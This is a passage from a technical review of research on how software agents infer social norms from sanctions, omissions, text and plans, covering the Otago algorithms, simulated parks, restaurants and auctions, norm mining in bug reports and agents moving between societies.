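The difference is large, but it mainly measures how fast a correct answer spreads. Each "yes" traced back to one of four punishers, who answered truthfully, so there was no false norm to spread. If one agent had wrongly believed that eating was prohibited, the faster rule would have spread that belief too.

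The 2013 version advises against having the agent skip the mining and ask a neighbour what the norms are as soon as it arrives, partly because so general a question invites a long answer and partly because the neighbour might lie. An agent that has already seen which acts precede sanctions is harder to mislead.

### Liars and bullies

Inference protects the agent from made-up prohibitions that no sanction has suggested, such as one on walking backwards. It doesn't protect the agent from a liar who says that eating, which is on the list, is prohibited. In the simulations, agents relied on one neighbour's answer, although the program could have made them ask several.

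In *Aspects of Active Norm Learning* (2011), Savarimuthu, Arulanandam and Purvis tested how many liars a population can include and still agree on a norm. A hundred agents had to agree whether to drive on the left or the right. They learned by watching how other drivers fared and by asking which side was the norm. When 25 or fewer of the agents were liars, the whole population had always agreed on a side after 200 iterations.

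That was misleading, because agreement could later break down. Liars persuaded some drivers to switch, those drivers did badly and switched back, and the cycle repeated. Full agreement lasted reliably only if no more than two of the hundred agents were liars. If only 80% of agents had to agree, the limit was 11 liars.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a newcomer in the park. The drivers treated advice as if they had followed it and earned the full reward, and they did not check it against any record of sanctions. They were also settling on a convention, so nobody was punishing violations and thereby reminding others of it. Still, the study shows that measuring a population only once, at a fixed time, can make it look much more resistant to lying than it is.

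Instead of asking, an agent could break the suspected norm to see what happens, as the 2013 version suggests. This would avoid the problem of other agents lying, but the agent would risk being sanctioned if its suspicion was correct. It would also need several attempts, because a violation can go unpunished. In the 2009 simulation, each of five punishers had a 6% chance of reacting to littering in the iteration when it happened and another 6% chance in the next. If these chances were independent, a litterer would go unpunished about 54% of the time (0.94 to the tenth power).

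Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test what happens when a rogue agent punishes acts at random, but they expect verification to deal with it, since a punisher can explain its reasons to anyone who asks. But bullies can give reasons too, and if four of them yelled at anyone wearing a hat and told anyone who asked that hats were prohibited, a newcomer would accept a norm against hats. Similarly, EMIL-A would accept a robber's demand as a norm if enough victims complied.

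The simulation does not clearly separate the two cases. At the start, four agents personally dislike litter, but the park has no group norm. Littering is not yet prohibited under Hollander and Wu's definition, which requires a majority to consider a rule valid. It becomes prohibited as the other agents infer the norm and confirm it to one another. The first agents to "identify" the norm are therefore helping to create it, so the experiments cannot show how accurately a newcomer would identify a society's existing norm.

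### Sanctions the agent cannot see

The method needs a visible sanction soon after the offence. If a driver speeds on Monday and is fined on Wednesday, an observer that remembers only 20 time steps, as in the 2013 experiment, will have forgotten the speeding. A longer memory would help, but would also add more irrelevant acts to each episode. The 2013 paper suggests recording only key events so that the same memory covers a longer period, but a newcomer can't easily tell which events are key before it knows the norms.

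Some sanctions are never visible, as when agents lower their opinion of an offender and stop dealing with it. In *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, a review of the field, Savarimuthu (2011) concludes that norms are difficult to mine where a loss of reputation replaces open punishment.

A norm that everybody obeys causes a similar problem because it produces no sanctions. The agent deletes group norms that sanctions no longer support, so it may drop the prohibition on littering either because the punishers have left the park or because nobody litters any more. It cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second, it may start littering, get yelled at and have to learn the norm again. EMIL-A handles this case better because it counts compliance as evidence.

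The largest assumption is that the agent can recognise a sanction. The 2009 paper treats this ability as a black box that takes in yelling and head-shaking and labels them as sanctions. The 2013 version calls the recognition problem difficult and leaves it to other research, which was trying to detect emotions from avatars' faces, chat messages and emoticons. But anger and disapproval do not always occur together. The signals also vary between societies. In Bulgaria, people traditionally shake their heads to say yes, so an agent with a fixed list of sanctions could mistake agreement for disapproval. To read sanctions correctly, the agent would need to know which society it was in, even though it was supposed to use the sanctions to learn about that society.

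The simulated worlds were also small. Andrighetto and colleagues, who included the Otago researchers, noted that agents in this line of work had only four actions in one study and eight in another. The 2013 version reports consistent results with up to 24 types of event, still far fewer than in a real restaurant.

With the untipped waiter, the algorithm would fail for another reason. The agent considers only what the customer did, so it cannot list the missing tip. It would list some of the customer's last acts before the shout as candidate prohibitions, and an honest neighbour would reject them all. *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) describes a second algorithm, which the group built on the same architecture to find missing acts.

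## Finding obligations from actions left undone (2010–2016)

The Otago group's algorithm for prohibitions cannot find the reason for the waiter's shout, because it searches only the acts in the agent's records, and the missing tip is not among them. To find such omissions, the group developed Obligation Norm Inference. With this algorithm, the agent compares the customer who did not tip with customers who were not shouted at, whose visits the algorithm for prohibitions ignored. The customer left countless things undone, but the agent considers only those that unpunished customers did, such as tipping.

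### Reconstructing the missing tip

The agent groups its observations by pair, so that what it saw pass between one customer and one waiter forms an episode. In the researchers' example it has ten episodes. It then works through four steps:

1. It puts the episodes that contain a sanction in one list and the other six in a second list.
2. In the sanctioned list, it looks for acts and sequences that occur in at least a set share of the episodes. At 100%, it finds "pay", "depart" and "pay, depart".
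3. In the unsanctioned list, it keeps the episodes in which the customer paid and later departed, whatever came in between. Two of the six qualify.
4. In those two, it looks for longer sequences that contain "pay, depart", again above a set share. At 100%, it finds "pay, tip, depart" and "eat, pay, tip, depart".

The sequences "pay, depart" and "pay, tip, depart" differ only in the tip, so the agent's first candidate norm is that a customer who has paid must tip. It then asks a neighbour to confirm this, as in the park example.

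The algorithm for prohibitions would have stopped after the second step. Here, the agent uses paying and departing to find comparable visits. A customer who is still eating has not tipped either, but has broken no norm and does not help the agent work out why the waiter shouted.

The longer candidate, "eat, pay, tip, depart", could give the agent too narrow a norm, as with "eat, litter" in the park. The agent might then not tip when it collected a takeaway.

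### What the comparison leaves out

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, in *A data mining approach to identify obligation norms in agent societies*, worked through an earlier version of the algorithm with an auction, where winners must pay for what they have won. The observer has ten episodes, three of them with a sanction. All three contain a bid followed by a win, and so do six of the other seven. With a threshold of 50%, the agent gets four candidates from those six. The last column below, which the algorithm does not calculate, follows from the same ten episodes:

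| Candidate sequence | Share of the six unsanctioned episodes | Share of the three sanctioned episodes |
|---|---|---|
| bid, win, pay | 83% | 0% |
| bid, win, receive | 50% | 0% |
| bid, win, pay, receive | 50% | 0% |
| receive, bid, win | 50% | 67% |

Payment is the first candidate on the list, and a neighbour confirms it. Receiving the goods is also listed because sellers send them to buyers who pay. The last candidate, receiving something before bidding, should not be listed. It was more common among the sanctioned bidders than among the others, so its absence cannot explain the sanctions. The algorithm keeps this candidate because it never checks that the extra act is missing from the sanctioned episodes. The agent has the data for this check and could save itself a question by running it.

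Only one unsanctioned episode has no payment after the win, and its record ends with the win, so the buyer may not have paid yet. An agent breaks an obligation only when the time for meeting it has run out, so the observer needs a way to tell when that happens. In the restaurant, the customer's departure marks the deadline, but the auction example has no such event.

Missed observations are also a bigger problem when an agent is looking for obligations than when it is looking for prohibitions. If the agent looks away while a customer tips, it records that the customer left without tipping and nobody reprimanded them, which is evidence against the norm. Savarimuthu noted in 2011 that few studies of norm learning had allowed for noisy environments.

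### The simulated restaurant

*Obligation norm identification in multi-agent societies* (Savarimuthu, 2010) describes the algorithm and a test of it in a restaurant with 50 agents: 25 customers who always tipped, 21 who never did and four waiters who sanctioned some of the non-tippers. Agents identified the tipping norm sooner when they could see further, remembered more events or asked more neighbours.

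The number of events the agent considered before each sanction, its window, had a large effect on accuracy. For each window size, the researchers ran the inference step 20 times:

| Window (events) | Runs in which tipping was the only candidate | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 4 |
| 2 | 30% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 55% | fewer than 2 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one, tipping was one of several candidate norms in another 65% of runs, and the agent missed it or found no norm in the remaining 30%. Each setting had only 20 runs, so 5% is a single run, but the trend is clear.

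A longer window probably helps because it rules out more explanations. An agent that knows only that the customer paid just before the shout must consider many things that other paying customers did. If it knows that the customer arrived, ordered, ate, paid and departed, tipping is the only customer action left in this simulation. A window of ten did no better than five because at most five events could precede a sanction.

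It also makes the 85% less impressive. In a real restaurant, customers who tip may also be the ones who thank the waiter or stack their plates, and the algorithm would list those acts as well. A longer window would not remove them, because they would also be missing from the visits that ended in a shout.

The two thresholds also affect how many candidates the agent has to ask about. One sets how common a sequence must be among the events that precede sanctions, and the other sets how common the longer sequence must be in comparable unsanctioned visits.

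| Threshold before sanctions | Threshold in unsanctioned visits | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 9 |
| 100% | 50% | 35 |
| 50% | 100% | 37 |
| 50% | 50% | 57 |

The strictest setting leads to the fewest questions, but it can exclude the real norm if waiters let some offenders go. A non-tipper who escapes a reprimand goes into the unsanctioned list and makes tipping look less common there. Suppose all 46 customers visit equally often and the waiters sanction half of the untipped visits. Tippers then account for only about 70% of the unsanctioned visits (25 / 35.5). One experiment set the second threshold at 80%, so an agent with a representative record would miss the norm. The waiters would have to sanction about 70% of the untipped visits for tipping to reach that threshold. The method therefore needs some people to break the norm and others to punish them fairly reliably.

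An agent that finds no norm can lower its thresholds or lengthen its memory and try again. In one test, an agent with a fixed memory of five events needed 99 inference steps to find the tipping norm, while one that could extend its memory needed 28. Trying again is sensible when a norm exists, but if the waiter is merely bad-tempered, an agent that keeps adjusting these settings will probably find a candidate norm anyway, and only its neighbours can correct it.

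### When the waiters stop shouting

The researchers also wanted agents to notice when a norm changed. They had each agent recheck a norm 50 iterations after finding it and delete it if the algorithm could no longer infer it. Then they stopped the waiters from punishing anyone between iterations 300 and 600. Agents began to drop the tipping norm at iteration 400, and by 500 none still held it. After punishment resumed, some agents had found the norm again by iteration 700, and all agents had by 850.

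During the pause, the 21 non-tippers kept leaving without a tip because the simulation gave them no other behaviour. The agents could see customers breaking the norm without consequences, so dropping it was reasonable. As in the park, though, they would also have dropped it if every customer had started to tip, because the algorithm cannot tell lapsed enforcement from full compliance. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Identifying Conditional Norms in Multi-agent Societies*. Having to relearn a norm is tolerable if the only consequence is being shouted at in a restaurant, but less so if the norm concerns fire doors.

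An agent could often tell from its own records whether enforcement had lapsed or everyone was complying. If enforcement had lapsed, the records would include customers who left without tipping and weren't punished. If everyone tipped, there would be no violations to punish, so the waiters' silence would not be evidence about the norm. An agent could therefore keep a norm until it had seen several violations go unpunished. If waiters usually punished half of the offenders, independently, there would be only about a 3% chance of five unpunished violations in a row while the norm was still enforced.

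This would help an agent that already holds the norm. A newcomer that arrives after everyone has learned to tip sees no sanctions, so the algorithm cannot start. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) likewise note that inference from sanctions works well where sanctions are common but is harder to apply where agents largely comply. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a method that uses other agents' plans instead.

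A related difficulty is that agents that learn norms in order to follow them can eliminate the evidence they rely on. The restaurant simulation avoided this by letting non-tippers identify the tipping norm without following it, so the sanctions continued. If they had begun to tip, the sanctions would have stopped, the agents would have deleted the norm, and the former non-tippers might have gone back to not tipping.

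### How much, and by when

An agent that knows it must tip also needs to know how much. Customers may owe 10% in one society and 20% in another, and an auction house may give winners an hour or a day to pay. Savarimuthu and colleagues extended the framework to such details in their paper on conditional norms, but they tested the extension on a prohibition. Agents in a park had to learn that they must not litter within 10 metres of a bin.

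Once an agent knows that the park prohibits littering, it measures how far each punished litterer was from the nearest bin and stores the largest distance. It can also ask a neighbour for its stored distance and adopt that distance if it is larger. In a park with 20 agents, four of them punishers, every agent had learned the prohibition by iteration 270 and the correct distance by iteration 410.

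One agent learned the prohibition on littering at iteration 90 but estimated that it applied only within 6 metres of a bin. It did not reach the correct distance of 10 metres until iteration 380. Until then, it might have littered 8 metres from a bin without expecting the reaction. Another agent learned the prohibition later, at iteration 110, but had the correct distance by iteration 190 because its route took it past more agents. Agents that asked their neighbours depended much less on the luck of their route.

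The stored distance can only grow. If one irritable punisher yells at somebody 15 metres from a bin, an agent that sees this will set the limit at 15 metres, and its neighbours may copy the figure. The researchers showed an agent adjusting when the punishers reduced the zone from 10 metres to 5, but the punishers had first stopped punishing for 250 iterations. During that pause, the agent deleted the norm and its distance, and it later started again from zero. Without the pause, the algorithm would not have lowered the estimate. For the same reason, an agent that walked straight from a strict park into a more lenient one would keep the strict park's limit.

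Learning the condition raised litterers' scores and lowered those of agents that never littered. In the simulation, littering gave the litterer one point and took a twentieth of a point from every agent, while a punishment took one point from the offender. Litterers that knew only the prohibition stopped littering altogether, but those that also knew the distance resumed outside the zone. More exact knowledge of the norm therefore does not necessarily make a newcomer a better member of the society, since the newcomer also learns what it can do without being punished.

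For tips, the agent would have to learn a minimum. If waiters shouted at customers who left 5% and 8%, it could infer that the norm required more than 8%. It could narrow the range by also noting tips that drew no complaint, whereas the method tested in the park uses only punished cases.

Deadlines are harder to identify. In the auction paper, Savarimuthu and colleagues imagine a society where winners have 120 minutes to pay. One observer sees winners take 100 minutes on average and another sees them take 150, so the two infer slightly different norms. But the average time buyers take can be shorter or longer than the auction house allows, so a buyer who treated 150 minutes as the deadline could pay late.

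The agent also needed to be told which condition to measure. The researchers assumed it had learned from experience that distance from a bin mattered, rather than, say, the time of day or who was watching. The same gap affects agents that move between societies. Such an agent could treat its current society as another condition, but nothing in the method would lead it to do so.

### Norms in bug reports

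Researchers moved beyond simulations to look for norms in open-source software projects, whose members leave long public records of their disagreements. In *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories*, Savarimuthu and Dam (2014) examined compliance with norms in three Java projects and proposed a design for mining norms from such records. In *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms*, Avery, Dam and colleagues then built a program called Norms Miner and tested it on bug reports from the Apache Ant and Eclipse projects.

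Norms Miner searches the text of bug reports for norms, because the reports do not contain sequences of acts and sanctions. It assumes that each report contains at most one norm and scores every sentence to find the one most likely to state it. A sentence scores higher if it is long, contains words such as "should" or resembles the report's title, and lower if it gives instructions for reproducing the bug. The program then classifies the selected sentence and tries to extract who must do what, and under which condition. From one report, it extracted the obligation that Ant "should regenerate new copies" if a certain file changes.

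The classes cover obligations and prohibitions that somebody has violated, and new ones that somebody wants. The researchers left out permissions because bug reports rarely discuss them. Two independent readers established which norms the reports contained, and the researchers compared the program's output with theirs:

| | Ant | Eclipse |
|---|---|---|
| Usable reports | 178 | 94 |
| Norms found by the readers | 162 | 64 |
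| Success in choosing the right sentence | 83% | 45% |
| Violated obligations recognised as such | 65% | 17% |
| Violated prohibitions recognised as such | 80% | 76% |
| Norms extracted | 33 | 10 |
| Extracted norms that were correct | 25 | 9 |

Most of what the program extracted was right, but it found only about one norm in seven. The researchers attribute this partly to its language tools, which were trained on newspaper articles and handled the jargon and loose grammar of bug reports poorly. Obligations were again harder to identify than prohibitions, even though the program was reading complaints rather than watching for omissions. It often mistook a violated obligation for a violated prohibition, an easy mistake because software that fails to do something required often produces an error it should not produce.

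The study is weak evidence about whether agents can identify the norms of a real society. Nearly all the extracted norms concerned how the software should behave rather than how developers should treat one another. Each norm came from a single sentence by one person, and the program did not check whether other members agreed with it or whether anyone enforced it. EMIL-A would have treated such a sentence as, at most, a candidate norm. Avery and colleagues reported that a preliminary run on a mailing list did capture norms between people, and proposed tracking compliance and sanctions in later work.

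The change of project from Ant to Eclipse is more informative. The researchers had used Ant's reports to tune the rules for choosing a sentence, and on Eclipse those rules found the right sentence for only 29 of the 64 norms. The program classified 21 of those 29 correctly, about as good a rate as on Ant. The method for telling kinds of norm apart therefore carried over to the second community, but the rules for recognizing how people express their norms did not.

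## Agents that move from one society to another (2009–2017)

The Otago researchers built agents that moved between societies on their own and had to work out the norms in each, whereas Avery and colleagues later moved their program from one software project to another themselves.

### Four parks

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes a simulated grid divided into four rectangles, each with its own society. An agent sees everyone in its own rectangle and nobody outside it. Of the 50 agents, 24 never litter, 22 litter, and four are punishers. Two punishers object to littering and react to 25% of the cases they see. The other two object to eating and react to 5%. All 50 agents can move between societies.

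The researchers followed one agent as it travelled between societies 3 and 4. It started in society 3, where it inferred a norm against eating, and moved to society 4 in iteration 64. It inferred the norm against littering there in iteration 115. It returned to society 3 in iteration 177, when punishers of both kinds were present, and had identified both prohibitions by iteration 250. The agent could therefore learn different norms in different places, but it did so slowly, taking 51 of the 113 iterations of its visit to society 4 to identify the local norm.

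Norms in these societies depended on very few punishers. The only punisher in society 4 left around iteration 164, and by iteration 200 no agent there still had the norm. Society 3 had lost both its punishers by about iteration 463, and both its norms had disappeared by iteration 560. Some agents dropped the norms when they rechecked them and found no sanctions, while others left and were replaced by newcomers who didn't know the norms.

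A punisher that moves to another society takes its norm with it. According to the 2013 paper, an agent may even punish others for breaking the norms of a group it used to belong to. This causes no confusion in the simulation, because a punisher's arrival brings the norm into force. Outside the simulation, an American tourist in New Zealand might scold another diner for not tipping, and a newcomer at the next table would record a sanction that doesn't reflect New Zealand's norms.

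The agents also adjust how often they check for norms and which acts they consider. Each time it enters a society, an agent starts by running its inference every five iterations and considering acts that precede at least 50% of sanctions. Whenever a check finds the norms unchanged, the agent waits five iterations longer before the next one and raises the threshold by five percentage points. If it finds no norm, it lowers the threshold by five points, and if it finds a new one, it returns to checking every five iterations.

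This saves computation in a stable society, but it makes the reset important. After nine unchanged checks in a row, which take 225 iterations, an agent waits 50 iterations before checking again. If it moved to another society at that point without resetting, it could spend much of a short visit following the norms of the society it had left.

### Remembering the norms of a society

The travelling agent twice had to learn the norm against eating, because agents in that experiment entered every society with no stored norms. In another experiment, Savarimuthu and colleagues let agents store the norms of each society they left and use them again when they returned. On average, about 80% of agents had identified the norm when they had this memory, compared with about 50% without it. The figures in the 2013 version are 77% and 47%.

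A returning agent benefits from memory because it can immediately ask a neighbour whether the old norm still holds. Without memory, it would first have to see enough sanctions to suspect a norm.

Memory helps less if the punishers have moved in the meantime, since the norms may have moved with them. It doesn't help at all if there are so many societies that the agent never returns to one. Agents still have to verify a remembered norm, which should limit the harm of an outdated memory to an unnecessary question, but this check can fail. In these experiments, any agent that held a norm could confirm it, so two agents returning after the punishers had left could confirm the same outdated norm to each other. They would keep it until they next rechecked it and noticed that nobody was punishing anyone.

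The agent must also link the memory to the right society. To use it, the agent must recognise which society it has returned to, which requires more than noticing that it has arrived somewhere new.

### Moving to where one fares better

The Otago researchers then let agents choose where to live. In this experiment there were two societies, and only society 2 had punishers. Each agent had a satisfaction level between 0 and 100, which started at 50 and changed as follows:

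- a litterer gained 1 point for littering and lost 1 when punished;
- a non-litterer lost 1 point on seeing somebody litter and gained 1 when it saw no littering;
- every agent lost a small amount for each piece of litter, equal to 1 divided by the number of agents in the society.

Agents first spent time in both societies. Then, every 50 iterations, each agent chose the society where it had been more satisfied. By iteration 160 the litterers had all moved to society 1, where nobody punished them, and by iteration 350 the non-litterers had all moved to society 2, away from the litter. In a longer run, the researchers moved the punishers to society 1 after 500 iterations, and the litterers and non-litterers switched societies.

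The agents did this without identifying any norm. Suppose each society has 25 agents and a litterer in society 2 has a 25% chance of being punished once. Littering there still earns it 0.71 points on average (1 − 0.04 − 0.25), but it would earn 0.96 in society 1, which has no punishers. The satisfaction scores eventually reflect this difference.

When agents used norm inference as well as their scores, they separated into the two groups 100 iterations sooner. A litterer that inferred the prohibition stopped littering and decided to leave, while a non-litterer that inferred it decided to stay. Inference helped because an agent could learn from other agents' punishments before it had been punished enough itself. Identifying the norm was useful because it sped up the separation, but agents that used only their scores ended up in the same arrangement.

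After the move, a newcomer that looked only for sanctions could not tell the society with the norm from the one without it. It would see no sanctions in society 1, which has no punishers, or in society 2, where nobody litters.

### Knowing that one has crossed a border

In all of these experiments, the agent knows when it has entered a new society. The researchers state this in a footnote and suggest that the agent may know the physical boundaries of its society. For example, an avatar in Second Life knows that it is moving from one community's location to another's.

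This assumption matters because the border determines which agents an observer can see, when it resets its settings and which memory it consults. In one of the 2013 paper's motivating scenarios, a visitor to a park in Second Life wonders whether the park's norms apply to all the parks there. The experiments do not test this, because the designers drew the borders in advance and gave each society its own record of events.

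Suppose instead that an agent visits two societies without realising that they are separate. Society A prohibits littering and society B prohibits eating. The agent sees ten sanctions in each, and none of the episodes contains both acts. It then runs the Otago algorithm, which lists acts that precede a large enough share of sanctions:

| Record | Preceded by littering | Preceded by eating | Norms at a 100% threshold | Norms at a 50% threshold |
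|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A, 10 sanctions | 100% | 0% | no littering | no littering |
| Society B, 10 sanctions | 0% | 100% | no eating | no eating |
| Both pooled, 20 sanctions | 50% | 50% | none | no littering, no eating |

If the agent keeps a separate record for each society, it identifies the right norms at either threshold. If it pools the records, it finds no norms at 100%, and at 50% it finds both prohibitions and applies them everywhere, so it would avoid eating in society A even though eating is allowed there. If it had spent longer in society A and seen 15 sanctions there and five in society B, it would find only the norm against littering at 50%, and would be sanctioned for eating in society B.

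The outcome is worse in a park where litter comes from food. If every litterer has just eaten, eating precedes all 20 sanctions, while littering precedes only ten. At a threshold of 100%, the agent would conclude that eating is prohibited and littering is not, which is the reverse of society A's norms.

Asking a neighbour only partly solves the problem, because the agent stores a confirmed norm without noting where it applies. In society A, a neighbour would confirm the norm against littering and reject the one against eating, so the agent would have the right norms there. But when it moved to society B, it would keep the norm against littering, and a neighbour there would eventually confirm the norm against eating as well.

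A short memory limits how long evidence from a previous society can mislead an agent. The agents in the main park experiment remembered only 20 time steps, so such evidence would soon have dropped out of the record. But an agent needs a longer memory when sanctions are rare or arrive late, and with a longer memory it can mix evidence from more societies.

Forgetting does not help when two societies share one place. If members of A and B use the same park, the agent never crosses a border, and its record looks the same as one from a single society with two norms. Each entry identifies the punisher and the offender, which could help distinguish the two cases, but the algorithm does not use this information. If certain punishers reprimand only certain agents, and those agents eat in front of everybody else without being reprimanded, the park probably contains two societies.

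An agent could try to find such groups by sorting others according to how they behave. In *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, a review of 35 studies, Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026) warn that groups found this way may differ in preferences or roles rather than norms. Waiters and customers in the same restaurant, for instance, behave very differently but share its norm about tipping. The agent must also decide how finely to divide people. If it divides them too finely, it will treat a single bad-tempered waiter as a separate society.

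Alcaraz and colleagues count the Otago work among the studies that detect sub-communities, and describe its method as based on movement. That classification is generous, because although the agents sorted themselves into groups by moving, they were given the borders of the societies they moved between.

### Visitors and their hosts

Moamin Mahmoud, Mohd Sharifuddin Ahmad and their co-workers treated the newcomer as a visitor to a host community. In *A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (2012), they gave the visitor three sources of evidence: the host system's log file, its interactions with local agents, and its observations of them. The visitor uses whichever of these are available. The log is useful because it can cover events from before the visitor arrived, including rare violations that a newcomer might wait a long time to see.

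In *Norms detection and assimilation in multi-agent systems*, by Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2012), a visiting agent learns the local norms because it gets no services or resources if it fails to fit in with them. Once it has detected the norms, it runs a second algorithm to request assimilation. The society's border is again given, since there is one host, the visitor knows which host it is visiting, and the log belongs to that host.

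The group's best-known method, the Potential Norms Mining Algorithm, puts observed events into a standard format, filters them and extracts potential norms. It is one of five parts of a larger technique, along with a belief base, an observation process, a verification process and an updating process. Mahmoud, Ahmad and Mohd Yusoff (2016) emphasise in *Development and implementation of a technique for norms-adaptable agents* that the visitor can update its norms even if no third party punishes anyone.

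The algorithm relies on how often agents behave in certain ways, so unlike the Otago algorithms, it can work in a society where everyone complies. The researchers tested the technique in a simulated elevator and found that it performed satisfactorily, but its success rate depended on how they set the environment's variables.

An elevator is a sensible place to test such a method because passengers seldom reprimand one another aloud. But an agent that only counts how often people do something could mistake a habit, such as going to the ground floor at six o'clock, for an obligation. Alcaraz and colleagues note that frequency methods are especially likely to confuse personal habits with group norms when the observer sees only a few agents, as it would in an elevator. Rare acts are no easier to interpret, because most of the things nobody does in an elevator are pointless there rather than forbidden.

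If many newcomers arrive at once and all learn by counting, they may copy each other's early behaviour. Alcaraz and colleagues point out that this can slow or prevent adaptation to new norms. The Otago agents are less exposed to this problem because they learn from sanctions, which newcomers don't produce by copying each other.

In *Building norms-adaptable agents from Potential Norms Detection Technique (PNDT)*, an agent looks for norms again when the variables of its local environment change, or when the amount of thinking it does about its behaviour changes. An agent that moved from a park to a library would therefore have a reason to look again without being told that the norms were different. But surroundings do not always show whether an agent has entered a new society. A restaurant in Auckland can look just like one in Chicago, while a park and a library in the same town may both belong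 to one society.

### Choosing a group to join

Mahmoud, Ahmad and Yusoff (2016), in *A norm assimilation approach for multi-agent systems in heterogeneous communities*, studied communities made up of several groups, where a new agent tries to join one by taking on its norms. The agent bases its decision on an internal belief about its own ability and an external belief about the cost of assimilating into each group. Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2014) built these two beliefs into a mathematical model in *Norms assimilation in heterogeneous agent community*.

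Suppose one group of trading agents expects replies within a second and another within an hour. A slow agent could identify the first group's norm but be unable to comply with it, so it should join the second group. In *How New Individuals Behave in a Heterogeneous Community*, Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent should choose its group carefully because other members will penalise it for violating norms that it cannot comply with. In their experiments, an agent calculated the cost of assimilation and decided which group to join.

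This improves on the Otago agents that sorted themselves into two societies, because those agents had to live in both before they could compare them. An agent that can estimate the burden of joining beforehand avoids the punishments it would suffer while finding out. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the agent knows each group's norms, so the agent has to identify those norms first.

The model also changes the newcomer's task to choosing which group it would like to belong to, and takes as given which groups exist and how they differ. Newcomers often have no such choice. A customer in New York owes a tip even if New Zealand's norms would suit them better, and a member of one trading group may still have to deal with members of the other. The agent then needs to know whose norms govern the exchange, which choosing a group does not settle.

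### Advice for visitors to virtual worlds

*Social norm recommendation for virtual agent societies* describes a system that could advise someone who enters a virtual world through an avatar. The avatar watches what others do, identifies the prohibitions and recommends whether to follow each one. The user can ignore the advice. The same output could guide a software agent directly.

The system counts acts that go unpunished, which the Otago algorithm leaves out. It calculates each act's punishment probability by dividing the number of times the act was punished by the number of times it occurred. If an act comes before five of ten sanctions, the Otago algorithm gives it a score of 50%. If the same act also occurred 15 times without punishment, its punishment probability is 5 / 20, or 25%.

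The avatar has no information about how long after an offence a sanction may come, so the system tries windows of every length, starting with the single act before each sanction. For each window, it ranks the acts by punishment probability and works down the list until it has enough acts to account for every sanction. It then keeps only the acts that appear in the lists for all the windows. In one example with 20 possible acts, three of them prohibited, a window of one act left all 20 as candidates. A window of ten acts left ten candidates, and a window of 19 left only the three prohibited acts. The smallest window that gives the shortest list also shows the longest delay between an offence and its punishment.

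This method needs neither a threshold chosen in advance nor a neighbour to confirm the result, so liars cannot mislead it. In tests where a few acts were much more common than others, it greatly reduced the number of false norms:

| Norms in force | Error | Older algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False norms per run | 5.62 | 0.13 |
| 1 | Missed norms per run | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3 | False norms per run | 5.19 | 0.05 |
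| 3 | Missed norms per run | 1.67 | 0.58 |

The remaining errors mostly involve prohibited acts that are rare. A common, harmless act often occurs by chance shortly before the same sanction, and the system may list it alongside the rare act or in its place. When all acts were equally common, the new algorithm made no errors, but the older one made almost none either.

To produce these results, each run used 50,000 sequences of 20 acts, or a million acts in all, far more than a visitor could observe in an afternoon. The acts were letters of the alphabet, and each norm prohibited a single act. The system could not have identified a norm against repeating an act, such as littering twice.

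After identification, the system rates each norm's salience, which here combines how often violations are punished with how common the act is. It also uses the punishment probability over time to decide whether the norm is emerging, growing, maturing, declining or decaying. It then looks up its advice:

| Salience | Emerging | Growing | Maturing | Declining | Decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | follow | follow | follow | follow | follow |
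| High | follow | follow | follow | follow | ignore |
| Low | follow | follow | follow | ignore | ignore |
| Very low | ignore | follow | follow | ignore | ignore |

The advice is about the risk of punishment as much as about the norm. People may still widely disapprove of an act after they stop punishing it, and a visitor who followed the table would offend them.

The system assumes that all the events in its record come from one society. If the record covered two societies that punish differently, the system would calculate the wrong punishment probabilities for both. Suppose agents litter 100 times in each society, and only the first society punishes littering, which it does ten times. The punishment probability is 10% in the first society and zero in the second, but the system would calculate 5% and give the same advice in both.

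An agent that judges a norm's life stage has even more need to know when it has crossed from one society into another. In one example, a norm's punishment probability falls from 0.96 to 0.17, and the system labels the norm as decaying. An agent that had unknowingly entered a more lenient society could record the same fall. When it returned, the probability would rise again and the norm would seem to be gaining strength, although neither society had changed.

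## Inferring norms without sanctions by recognising plans (2013–2015)

Sanctions are rare where agents mostly comply, so Oren and Meneguzzi proposed at a 2013 workshop that an agent should learn norms from compliance instead. Their agent infers what other agents are trying to do, works out other ways they could have done it, and looks for options that nobody takes.

This helps to separate forbidden acts from pointless ones, which simple counting cannot do. If an act would have helped people reach their goals and they all avoid it anyway, it probably isn't pointless. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that agents that only observe may still struggle to identify prohibitions when everyone complies, and lists avoidance in plans as one clue that does not depend on enforcement.

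### Goals and alternatives

Plan recognition means inferring an agent's goal, and the rest of its plan, from the actions seen so far. Someone who buys a plane ticket and takes a bus to the airport is probably about to fly somewhere.

The observer finds the alternatives through hierarchical task planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until only simple actions remain. For example, an agent can travel to another city by plane or train. Flying involves buying a ticket, getting to the airport and taking the flight, and the agent can get to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport. A library of such breakdowns defines every plan an agent could follow.

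The recogniser uses the same library in reverse, working upwards from the observed actions to the goal. Oren and Meneguzzi compare this to parsing a sentence. The library determines which actions can form a task, just as a grammar determines which words can form a phrase.

A norm in this system has three parts: whether it is an obligation or a prohibition, the task during which it applies, and the step or situation that must or must not occur during that task. In one example, the norm prohibits passing through London while travelling, so a traveller who flies from Aberdeen to Paris via London breaks it.

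### A short road that nobody takes

Suppose drivers can get from a station to a harbour in three ways. Mill Lane is short and leads straight there. The other two routes take either Church Street or School Road and then cross a bridge. A newcomer knows all three routes but not the local norms.

It begins by treating every possible obligation as a candidate and has no candidate prohibitions. For each trip it sees, it then does the following:

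1. It infers the driver's goal and plan.
2. It marks every road the driver used as allowed, since the basic algorithm assumes that nobody breaks a norm.
3. It drops any obligation to use a road that the driver did not use.
4. It generates the other plans with the same start and goal, and adds their unused roads to the candidate prohibitions, unless it has already marked them as allowed.

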